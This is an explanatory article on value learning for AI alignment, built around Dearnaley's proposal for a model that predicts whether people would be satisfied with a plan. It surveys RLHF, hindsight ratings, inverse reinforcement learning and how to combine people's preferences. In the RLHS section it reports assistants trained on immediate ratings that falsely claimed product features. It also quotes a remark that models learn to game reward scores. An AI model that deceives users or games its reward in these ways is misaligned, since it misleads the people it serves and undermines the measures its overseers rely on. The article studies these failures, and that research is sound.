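# Training language models to predict what people would want from a plan: value learning as an approach to AI alignment

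## The proposal and the ideas it builds on

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Because nobody can write down in full what people want, the system learns it from evidence and acts on its current best estimate. The older alternative is to write a goal by hand and have the system pursue it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gave the usual argument against this, that putting values directly into code is very difficult and mistakes could do serious harm. Armstrong added that learning values during development is closer to what human children do.

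For years value learning was mostly a theory about machines that nobody knew how to build. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made it more practical. They learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing, much of it about what people enjoy, regret and complain about. One proposal would use this knowledge by training a language model, called a satisfaction predictor, to read a plan and predict whether people would be satisfied with the results. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, would use the predictor to check their plans before acting.

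### The proposal

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer in Silicon Valley who works with language models, proposed the idea in January 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum where AI alignment has long been discussed. He was responding to a contest in which another user offered 1,000 dollars for the best short plan for training and deploying a very large model. The user described an imaginary company that was about to train the model and was mildly worried that it might somehow kill its makers.

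Dearnaley's entry would add a new kind of training data and a new skill to go with it. The model receives a detailed description of something that people have not yet tried, such as a plan, a product, a law or a work of art, and answers these questions:

- Once people have tried it, will they generally be happy with the results?
- How happy or unhappy will they be?
- How confident is this prediction?
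- How certain is it that nothing very bad will happen, of the kind that would leave people extremely unhappy?
- What changes would improve the proposal, and how do the answers above come out for each change and for suitable combinations of changes?

Dearnaley likened the task to sentiment analysis, in which a program decides whether a text, such as a customer's review, is favourable. This task is much harder because the program has to answer before anyone has written the review. Tests of the program's confidence should also include some cases so far from anything in the training data that the right answer is "I have no idea".

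Suppose a town has a single bus route that carries about 400 passengers a day, and the council is considering replacing it with six door-to-door vans that residents book by phone. A satisfaction predictor might read the plan and forecast an average satisfaction of 6 out of 10 among residents a year after the change, with a plausible range from 3 to 8. It might estimate a 2 per cent chance that somebody comes to serious harm, for instance because a dialysis patient cannot get through on the phone and misses treatment. It might also suggest keeping the bus at school times and hiring more people to answer the phone. These two changes give three variants to score alongside the original plan: each change alone, and both together. Five changes would give thirty-one, so the restriction to suitable combinations matters.

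The other half of Dearnaley's proposal is about how an agent built on the model uses the answers. The agent should ask these questions about its own plans every time, without prompting from the user. If the forecast is bad or unclear, it should look for another plan. If the forecast is hopeful but uncertain, it should first try the plan on a small scale or prepare a fallback. An agent working for the town might run the vans in one district for two months and keep the buses in the depot, ready to return. Dearnaley suspected that an agent that knows what people will think would be fairly easy to train to act on that knowledge, but insisted that developers check for both the knowledge and the behavior.

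The proposal was a few paragraphs long and was not supported by any experiment. Dearnaley called the training data the hard part and suggested sources ranging from product reviews to local council minutes. Dearnaley also warned that any model as capable as the best of that time would need extensive safety testing, whether or not its makers adopted the idea.

Dearnaley's entry did not win the contest and was not among the highlights in the organiser's account, *Decent plan prize winner & highlights*. The prize went to an entrant named Lovre, who advised companies to spend as much time and computing power on attacking the model and improving its safety as on training it, and to pause training during these checks. The most similar highlighted entry came from Tim Babb, who suggested asking a model to list and score the benefits and harms of its own output, then adjusting the model to lower the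 harm score. The organiser had never seen that basic idea stated explicitly, and wondered whether trying to maximise benefit could go wrong. The result is weak evidence about the merit of Dearnaley's proposal, because a single judge was looking for short advice that a company could follow at once.

### Where value learning comes from

Daniel Dewey is the usual starting point. joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, in *Value Learning*, a reference entry on LessWrong, credit Dewey with suggesting the method in 2011, and although Dearnaley is hardly an independent witness, Armstrong cites the same paper, beside a 2012 one by Goertzel and Pitt. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to building advanced machines by reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Such a machine pursues the reward even where the reward and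 human goals part company. Dewey's alternative agent has no single fixed goal. It holds a pool of candidate utility functions, each of them a rule for scoring how well things have gone, and it gives each candidate a probability that depends on what the agent has done and observed. The value of a possible history $h$ of actions and observations is then an average over the candidates:

$$V(h)=\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

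The agent considers the histories that could follow from each available action, weights the value of each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average value. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings a customer a sandwich, where the right utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the drone assigns a 70 per cent probability to "home", and that a sandwich is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying to the home then scores 0.7 and flying to the workplace 0.3. If checking where the customer is reduces the value by 0.1, checking first scores 0.9. The drone therefore has a reason to learn before it delivers, although nobody gave it learning as a goal.

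In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked how a machine might acquire such knowledge of values in practice. Soares argued that a machine intelligent enough to understand what its designers intended would not necessarily act as they intended. The paper considered training a system on labelled examples of what to value, but such examples always leave some distinctions open. If every good outcome in the training data contains smiling people and no bad one does, the system cannot tell from the data whether outcomes were labelled good because people were happy or because they were smiling. Soares wanted a system that would notice such an ambiguity and ask its operators about it.

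Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar design by criticising the whole field of AI, which had for decades built machines to optimise objectives that people fixed in advance. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that a machine's only aim should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell and colleagues had earlier formalised this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot does well by watching and asking. If passengers tell a survey that the vans are fine and then buy cars, their purchases give the robot evidence about their preferences that a satisfaction score does not.

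Dearnaley proposed using a language model in this scheme. In *All of RogerDearnaley's Comments + Replies*, the agent's goal is to "want whatever outcomes the humans want", and the agent has to find out the details. Elsewhere, Dearnaley says that such an agent should act in full accord with human values, that it does not fully know what they are and so has to learn, and that it has some initial beliefs about them. A language model can supply these beliefs because it already contains a very large amount of information about human values. Dearnaley also considers training a language model a fairly good approximation to Bayesian learning, which revises probabilities in proportion to the evidence, so the agent could learn more about those values through further training. Dearnaley claims that a learner of this kind corrects its remaining errors if it starts close enough to the truth.

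The satisfaction predictor is much simpler than Dewey's agent. Dewey's mathematics separates doubt about what will happen from doubt about how good it would be, whereas the predictor gives one forecast that mixes the two. A wide range in the forecast for the van plan might mean that nobody knows how long callers will have to wait, which a transport engineer could estimate. Or it might mean that nobody knows how much older residents would mind arranging every trip in advance, which the council would have to ask them. An agent choosing between a simulation and a survey needs to know which kind of doubt it has, and it can't learn this from the questions in Dearnaley's list. The predictor also doesn't change between rounds of training, whereas Dewey's agent revises its probabilities with each observation. To address this, Dearnaley proposes fine-tuning the model on new information (training it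 a little further) or retraining it from time to time.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers already train language models on human judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that RLHF could train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

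1. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers use these choices to train another model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

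Raters choose between answers because most people find that easier than giving consistent marks. The reward model has to turn the choices into scores, and for this developers commonly use a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

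$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot how to reach the hospital now that the bus has gone. Answer A gives the booking number and the hours of service, and the reward model scores it 2.0. Answer B is vaguer and scores 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts that 82 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. During training, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of such choices.

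The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank answers to one request, but its scale has no zero point separating outcomes people would be glad of from those they would be sorry about. This hardly matters for a chatbot, which has to give some answer, but the town needs such a point. If the council compares three van schemes that would all leave residents worse off than the bus did, one will still rank first. Answering Dearnaley's second question, how happy or unhappy people will be, therefore requires either ratings on a fixed scale or comparisons that always include the option of leaving things as they are.

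Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a blunter complaint in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in August 2024. Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kinds of answer that raters tend to like, which is a stand-in for solving the user's problem. He added that developers cannot run the process for very long because the language model soon learns to game the scores. Dearnaley's proposal tries to address the first complaint, but a satisfaction predictor is still open to the second, because its scores are also imperfect and an agent can search for plans that exploit them.

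### Scoring results instead of answers

In RLHF, the score reflects a rater's immediate judgment after reading an answer. The proposal replaces that judgment with a forecast of what people will think after they have lived with the consequences.

Suppose the council receives two memos, a confident, well-organised one recommending the vans and a dull one recommending keeping the bus. Raters who see only the memos may well prefer the confident one, and a reward model trained to predict their choices would be right to score it higher. But about half of the 400 passengers travel in the two busiest hours of the day. If each of them phones in the hour of travel and a call takes three minutes, the town needs five people answering phones continuously during those hours. If the confident memo's plan provides only two, residents may be angry a year later, and keeping the bus would have served them better.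 A satisfaction predictor has to foresee this problem, so it must account for telephones and rush hours as well as people's tastes.

Raters in RLHF can also consider consequences, and developers can tell them to. An expert rater might do the same arithmetic and mark the confident memo down. But the reward model then learns the rater's forecast, including the rater's mistakes, while the satisfaction predictor is supposed to learn from what actually happened.

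That kind of evidence is slow to collect. A rater can compare two answers in minutes, but it takes a year to see how the vans work out, and a town that keeps its bus never learns how the vans would have done. Residents' satisfaction also depends on things outside the plan, such as a hard winter or a rise in petrol prices, so one town's experience is only weak evidence about vans in general.

For literature, Dearnaley has suggested something halfway between the two methods. People who build image generators have had success with models that learn to score a picture's aesthetic quality from pictures that people labelled. A similar model for books could learn from sales, awards and good reviewers' opinions, then estimate a new work's likely sales and critical reception from its text. Sales and critical reception are results in the world that arrive after publication, as the proposal requires.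 But a reader's pleasure in a novel comes from the same text that the model reads, whereas a passenger's satisfaction depends on more than the council's planning document. The satisfaction predictor also has to take into account the drivers, the phone line and the weather.

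## Choosing what the model should predict

A satisfaction predictor learns from past plans, each paired with a number for how people felt about it. Someone has to choose what that number measures. A council that replaces its bus with vans could collect at least six such numbers, and models trained on different ones might give different recommendations about whether to keep the bus.

| Target | How the town could measure it | Where it misleads |
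|---|---|---|
| Approval on reading the plan | A poll of residents who have read the council's document | It favours persuasive writing, and most readers will not notice that the phone desk is too small |
| Immediate rating | A score out of 10 at the end of a booking call, before the van comes | It reflects the operator's manners and the promised pick-up time |
| Hindsight rating | A score out of 10 after a year of vans | It is slow, it misses people who have moved away, and those who stay may have got used to less |
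| Later behaviour | Trips per month, cars bought, a council vote to bring back the bus | People without a car keep riding whatever they think, and councils also reverse plans to save money |
| Reported life satisfaction | A yearly survey question about life as a whole | Transport is a small part of life, so other events drown its effect |
| Informed and reflective endorsement | A vote by randomly chosen residents after a weekend of evidence and discussion | The group is small, and whoever picks the evidence can steer it |

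Approval and immediate ratings are cheap to collect and available within days. But both depend on what residents expect to happen, so anything that raises their expectations also raises the score.

Behaviour can be recorded without asking anyone to fill in a form, but people can only choose from the options they have. A dialysis patient with no car will book the van three times a week even if half the calls go unanswered, and a count of trips would make this patient look like a loyal customer.

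Life satisfaction covers effects that nobody thought to ask about, but it is nearly useless for a plan of this size. If the town has 20,000 residents and the vans lower the life satisfaction of each of the 400 passengers by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, the town's average falls by 0.004. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average from a survey of 1,000 residents has a standard error of about 0.063, roughly sixteen times the effect. Life satisfaction would suit a plan that changes most people's lives, such as moving the town off a flood plain.

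What people would endorse if they knew the facts and had thought them over is closest to what value learning aims at, but nobody can observe it directly. A weekend panel shows what a few dozen residents concluded from one set of briefings. This is useful for checking other measures, but panels are far too expensive to repeat for thousands of training examples, so hindsight ratings are the most practical main target.

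### Ratings before and after the results

Some experimental evidence favors hindsight ratings over immediate ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that RLHF goes wrong when raters have to guess how advice will turn out, because the assistant can influence the guess. An assistant that makes customers too hopeful gets good ratings, so training reinforces the behavior.

They defined two quantities to separate the guess from the outcome. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, for example whether a television really has the resolution that the customer needs. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind, and $EU(s,z)$ the utility that the customer can expect from then on. The foresight value averages this utility over the human's beliefs about the world, $b^H$. The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs of the AI's world model, $P^W$, which is a model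 that predicts outcomes:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H}[EU(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[EU(s,z)]$$

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and buys a television because the assistant says it is 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the customer is 95 per cent sure of the claim, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If the world model gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90, or −0.80. The assistant can make a bad purchase look good to the customer by lying, but the lie can't affect a world model that never sees the conversation, so even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to lie.

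People also need time to live with a result, and Liang and colleagues worked out how much asking early can matter. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of each period relative to the one before it, and let the reward in each period lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A comparison of two policies that stops after $N$ periods misjudges the difference in their value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

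If monthly satisfaction with the bus or the vans is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the total can't exceed 10. A survey after 12 months could be wrong by up to 2.5, and one after 36 months by up to 0.2. These are worst cases, but they show why a single survey in the first month would be a poor basis for training.

The experiments began in simulated shops. Each shop offered three products from one of ten categories, such as laptops or refrigerators, and each product had a price and eight features. The assistant saw all the features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged which of two conversations had given better service. The customer's true utility was:

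- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked what the customer needed
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays 1,500 dollars for a suitable television when another suitable one costs 1,200 therefore scores 0.8.

The team trained small assistants on about 10,000 of these judgements for each kind of shop. With immediate ratings, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Assistants trained this way claimed features the products lacked. When the simulated customers learned part of the outcome before rating, the average rating was 0.41 and the true utility was 0.18. Even when the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility reached 0.12. The pattern also appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and advice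 on online courses.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for the shopping task. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and half used one trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS). Each participant had a requirement for the product, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was based on these choices.

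| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equal, and might have picked the one with nearly three times the regret. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when an assistant knows something the customer doesn't.

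It is weaker evidence that hindsight ratings will work for plans. The assistants were small models trained on data from simulated raters. Participants could ask only about the price and the feature they needed, and the models had generated their replies in advance. More importantly, buyers learned only one fact, moments after buying, and it was already in the product table. No such table exists for how the vans will turn out, so to simulate hindsight for the council, a developer would need a model that can already forecast this, which is what the satisfaction predictor is meant to do. The hindsight was also incomplete, because people who bought nothing were told nothing further. A customer whom the assistant had talked out of a suitable product never found out that it was suitable.

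### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

People can be polite or careless in surveys, and economists have long preferred to infer what people want from what they choose. AI researchers do something similar with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The method can do well on a narrow task. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

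Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Suppose a passenger takes the bus on 80 per cent of mornings and drives on the rest. The usual model makes the probability of an action proportional to $e$ raised to its value. If the bus has a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and the car a reward of ln 0.2, or −1.61, the model reproduces these frequencies exactly. The same method works for any behaviour, by taking the logarithm of how often each action occurs. The resulting reward means only that the person likes doing what they do, and leaves out the reason for the trip, such as reaching a clinic at the end of the line.

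A reward for reaching the clinic could fit the passenger's behaviour on the same mornings just as well. If the clinic moves to another town, a model with the clinic reward predicts that the passenger will stop riding, while a model with the logarithmic reward predicts no change. A model that fits past behaviour perfectly may therefore be wrong about new plans, because plans change what actions lead to. Researchers address this problem by adding assumptions, such as a known reward for one action in each situation, or by observing people in settings where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences.

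More settings don't necessarily help when people also make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions, errors included. A planner and reward together fit the behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They proved that any reward can fit any behaviour, by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

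Take a resident who always drives and never books a van. Here are three explanations:

- The resident values driving at 1 and the van at 0, and picks the option with the highest value.
- The resident values driving at −1 and the van at 0, and picks the option with the lowest value.
- The resident values both at 0 and drives out of fixed habit.

All of them predict that the resident will drive every day, no matter how long the council watches. But the council should leave the resident alone if they prefer driving, and hide the car keys if they hate it.

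Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where the simplest is the one described by the shortest computer program. Two minus signs turn a sensible explanation into its perverse opposite and add almost no length. "They want whatever they do" is among the shortest explanations. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, since it has to include how much that person forgets, puts off and misjudges. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to include the size of that effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that realistic accounts are longer but did not prove it. Even without that claim, the minus signs are enough to show that simplicity can't pick out the sensible explanation.

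*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that researchers will never completely remove this kind of ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Choosing a route may be one such domain, but town planning probably isn't. Suppose a resident who hasn't taken the bus in years signs a petition to save it. They may care about neighbours who can't drive, want the bus as insurance against old age, or simply dislike change. The signature is consistent with all three motives, but only someone who dislikes change is likely to be content once the vans are familiar.

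### Whether shared assumptions are enough

People often agree about what someone wants and whether they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as choosing sensibly, and that they cannot have learned these from watching behaviour alone. A language model might learn them from text. People write that they regret buying a car, that they meant to phone earlier, or that a neighbour is just being stubborn, and each remark helps to distinguish what someone wants from what they do by mistake.

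*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes two suggestions along these lines. Language models seem to learn roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean from how people use them, and researchers could build this knowledge into models of human decisions. Researchers could also assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A passenger who takes the familiar bus without looking into the vans would then be saving effort, and the choice would be only weak evidence that the passenger prefers buses.

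Strictly, the proof applies to text too, because writing is also behaviour. People who always wrote the opposite of what they wanted could produce the same books and reviews. Inferring what people want from text therefore requires assuming that they mostly mean what they write. Few would object to that assumption, so text probably does rule out the perverse explanations.

It helps less with the petition. Armstrong and Mindermann list evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model trained on everybody's writing would absorb several conflicting sets of assumptions, and its developers would still have to choose among them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued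 for their suggestions without testing them. Researchers could test them directly by giving a model the circumstances and choices of several hundred residents, asking it to predict which choices the residents would later call mistakes, and comparing its predictions with what the residents said a year later.

A satisfaction predictor doesn't need all this, because it forecasts a rating without inferring a hidden reward. But choosing what it should predict raises the same problem. Training on hindsight ratings assumes that residents' ratings after a year are a better guide to what they wanted than their votes before the change or the cars they have bought since. That is a normative assumption, and developers should state it openly.

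### When people disagree

An average rating doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose all 400 passengers rate the bus 6 out of 10. With the vans, 320 would give a 6.5 because the service comes to the door. The other 80 can't manage the phone line, and their rating would drop to 2, or to 4.5 in a milder case.

| Score | Bus | Vans, if 80 passengers drop to 2 | Vans, if 80 passengers drop to 4.5 |
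|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Median | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Worst-off passengers | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

A council that goes by the mean keeps the bus in the severe case and switches to vans in the mild one. The two options have the same mean at a rating of 4, where 80 losses of two points cancel 320 gains of half a point. A council that goes by the median switches in both cases, and would do so even if the 80 people's ratings dropped to zero. A council that protects the worst-off keeps the bus in both cases.

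All three rules have drawbacks. The mean assumes that one person's 6 is equal to another's, which nobody can check. Protecting the worst-off lets a single very unhappy resident block almost anything. The answer also depends on whom the council counts. Suppose 40 housebound residents cannot reach the bus stop, rate the bus 1, and would rate the vans 5. If the council includes them in the severe case, the two means become equal, and the lowest score is 1 with the bus and 2 with the vans, so protecting the worst-off now favours the vans.

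Developers who train a reward model on comparisons adopt a rule for combining people's preferences without choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to each alternative. When the only options are a bus and vans, this is a majority vote. Since 80 per cent of passengers prefer the vans, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the vans' score ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, above the bus's. The gap is the same whether the other passengers drop to 2 or to 4.5, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much.

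The two cases in the table thus produce identical comparisons, although the bus has the higher mean in one and the vans have the higher mean in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility. Numerical ratings can, if people use the scale honestly and in the same way. They illustrated the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

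Borda count also rewards strategic answers. Suppose 60 of 100 residents rank vans first, the bus second and no service last, while the other 40 rank the bus first, vans second and no service last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, vans win by 160 to 140. If the 40 pretend to prefer no service to vans, the vans' total drops to 120 and the bus wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a partial remedy. The model gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one, to represent "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model can't see, such as who the rater is. In one version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance that a rater prefers option $a$ to option $b$ is

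$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 0.5, the chance is about 81 per cent. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. In both, the spread represents inconsistency among the raters' choices, so it needn't shrink to nothing as the data grow.

One test of the method used a dataset that mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness and did not label which was which. In the version that predicts means and spreads, the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone, and 77 per cent when it trained on harmlessness alone. With the mixture, the figure fell to 53 per cent, a sign that the data lacked something important.

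The team also tried prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of these prompts. The version with fixed scores did worse at first, at 32 per cent. When the researchers scored each answer cautiously, by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was then 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

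The method still learns from comparisons, so it can't reliably measure how much worse off a plan leaves the people who lose from it. A satisfaction predictor trained on ratings could do better by forecasting the share of people at each score. It would also have to distinguish disagreement among passengers from uncertainty about what they would think. A forecast that four passengers in five will be at 6.5 and one in five at 2 gives the same spread of scores as an 80 per cent chance that everyone is at 6.5 and a 20 per cent chance that everyone is at 2. A trial run could resolve the uncertainty, but it would only confirm the disagreement, and the council would still have to decide what it owes the 80 passengers.

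### The case against preferences as the target

The approaches described so far aim to find out what people prefer and give it to them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think is the wrong goal for any AI system with broad responsibilities. They accept learned scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Choosing journeys for a single passenger might count as such a task, but it is harder to argue that setting a town's transport policy does.

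One of their arguments is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a score leaves out. One resident may rate the vans 3 because they arrive late, and another because the bus drivers lost their jobs. Punctual vans would satisfy only the first resident, but a model given only the scores couldn't tell the two apart. Some options also can't be compared on a single scale. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good, but scores out of ten can only rank one above the other or tie them.

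The wording of a question matters too, because people can judge a plan by their own welfare or by everything they care about. Residents whose own journeys improve may still think the town should not abandon its dialysis patients. "How satisfied are you with your journeys?" and "Was the change right for the town?" could get opposite answers, and either answer might be labelled "satisfaction" in a training set.

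Preferences also change. When they change because people learn new facts, a system can aim at what people would want if they were better informed. But suppose a resident gives up the evening choir because the vans stop at six, and after a year no longer misses it. The hindsight rating recovers even though the resident has lost something, and it is hard to call the new preference better informed than the old one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with an AI system, so a system that satisfies those preferences may have helped to create them.

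These assumptions are common in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these papers, 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87 per cent relied on maximising utility, and 91 per cent named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

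The sample probably overstates how common it is to treat values as preferences, because the team started from papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about training on human preferences or feedback. Some of the judgements were also unreliable. Readers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences, but only 51 per cent on whether it treated them as fixed or changing. The count measures how widespread an assumption is, but not whether it does any harm.

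Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant, for instance, admits when a choice is hard and leaves it to the user. They point out that RLHF raters already do something like this when they judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness. But agreeing on standards is no easier than agreeing on vans, and the 80 passengers and the 320 may want different standards.

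Standards and forecasts can also be combined. The council might decide that no change to transport may cut anyone off from medical treatment, however happy everyone else would be. It could then use a predictor to estimate whether the vans would break that rule, and compare satisfaction only among the plans that follow it.

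## Collecting plans whose results are known

A model can learn to forecast hindsight ratings only if someone has collected such ratings with the plans they refer to. Dearnaley was unsure where to find them and offered to split the contest's prize with anyone who suggested good sources. A useful record needs a description of the plan written before anyone knew the outcome, and a later measurement of how the people affected felt about it. Most of the sources Dearnaley listed have only one of the two.

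### Dearnaley's suggestions

Online shops have huge numbers of plans and results, with the seller's description serving as the plan and the buyers' reviews as the result. Dearnaley thought reviews would make a cheap test but not a great training set. Many buyers review a tent before they have spent a wet week in it, so the rating is close to an immediate one. They also chose the tent because they expected to like it, whereas the vans would replace the bus for everyone who used it.

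Council minutes are closer to what the town needs. Dearnaley imagined matching each proposal to the council's vote, to polls of residents one to five years later, and to any later repeal. Records of council meetings are easy to find. *LocalView, a database of public meetings for the study of local politics* (Barari and Simko, 2023) contains 139,616 videos of US local government meetings, with transcripts, from 1,012 places. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) covers more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities. *CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 sets of minutes from six Portuguese municipalities, annotated by hand to show what each council discussed and who voted which way. The annotations end with the vote, so they don't show whether residents were glad of the plans their council adopted.

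Polls about single local decisions are much harder to find, and national surveys include too few people from any one town to replace them. In a country of 80 million, a survey of 30,000 people would include seven or eight residents of a town of 20,000. The closest match is *LOCC-GER*, a database of local climate policies in Germany. It comes with synthetic opinion data, which researchers can use to work out how to link the policies to a long-running German panel survey, but they would need the real survey data to learn what people thought.

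Dearnaley also wanted the internal records of large organisations, ideally design histories that show each rejected draft, the reason for rejecting it, what the company finally sold and how customers received it. These would supply the alternatives that public records often lack. This information is scattered across documents written a year or more apart, so someone would have to collect all the documents about one project and put them in date order. The model would then read the first half of the history and predict the second.

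Companies now buy and sell such archives. In August 2026, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the emails, chats and documents of the US carrier Spirit Airlines with a $10 million bid (Bomey, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), the archive includes 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, and one broker has handled more than 150 sales of data from startups that were closing. No company has published a test of whether training on this material works better than the alternatives.

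A judge approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google in November. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reported that Google had agreed to exclude employees' health data and their safety and disciplinary records after the flight attendants' union objected. The exclusion protects people who never expected an AI company to read their files, but it may also remove some of the best evidence about plans that hurt somebody.

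Dearnaley's last suggestion was textbooks in the social sciences, design and crafts, partly because they come with test questions. A book on ergonomics might explain why older people struggle with phone menus, which the council should know. But the answer keys contain the author's view of what works, and authors tend to pick case studies that teach a clear lesson, so textbooks are better as background reading than as a source of labels.

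### Archives of experiments

Experimenters usually write down the plan, measure the response, and include a comparison group. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues converted 210 such studies into a dataset called SocSci210 (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). Each entry records a person's characteristics, their experimental condition, the question, and their answer. In one entry, a conservative 42-year-old woman reads that most Americans face an insecure economic future, then rates how worried she is about the economy from 1 to 7.

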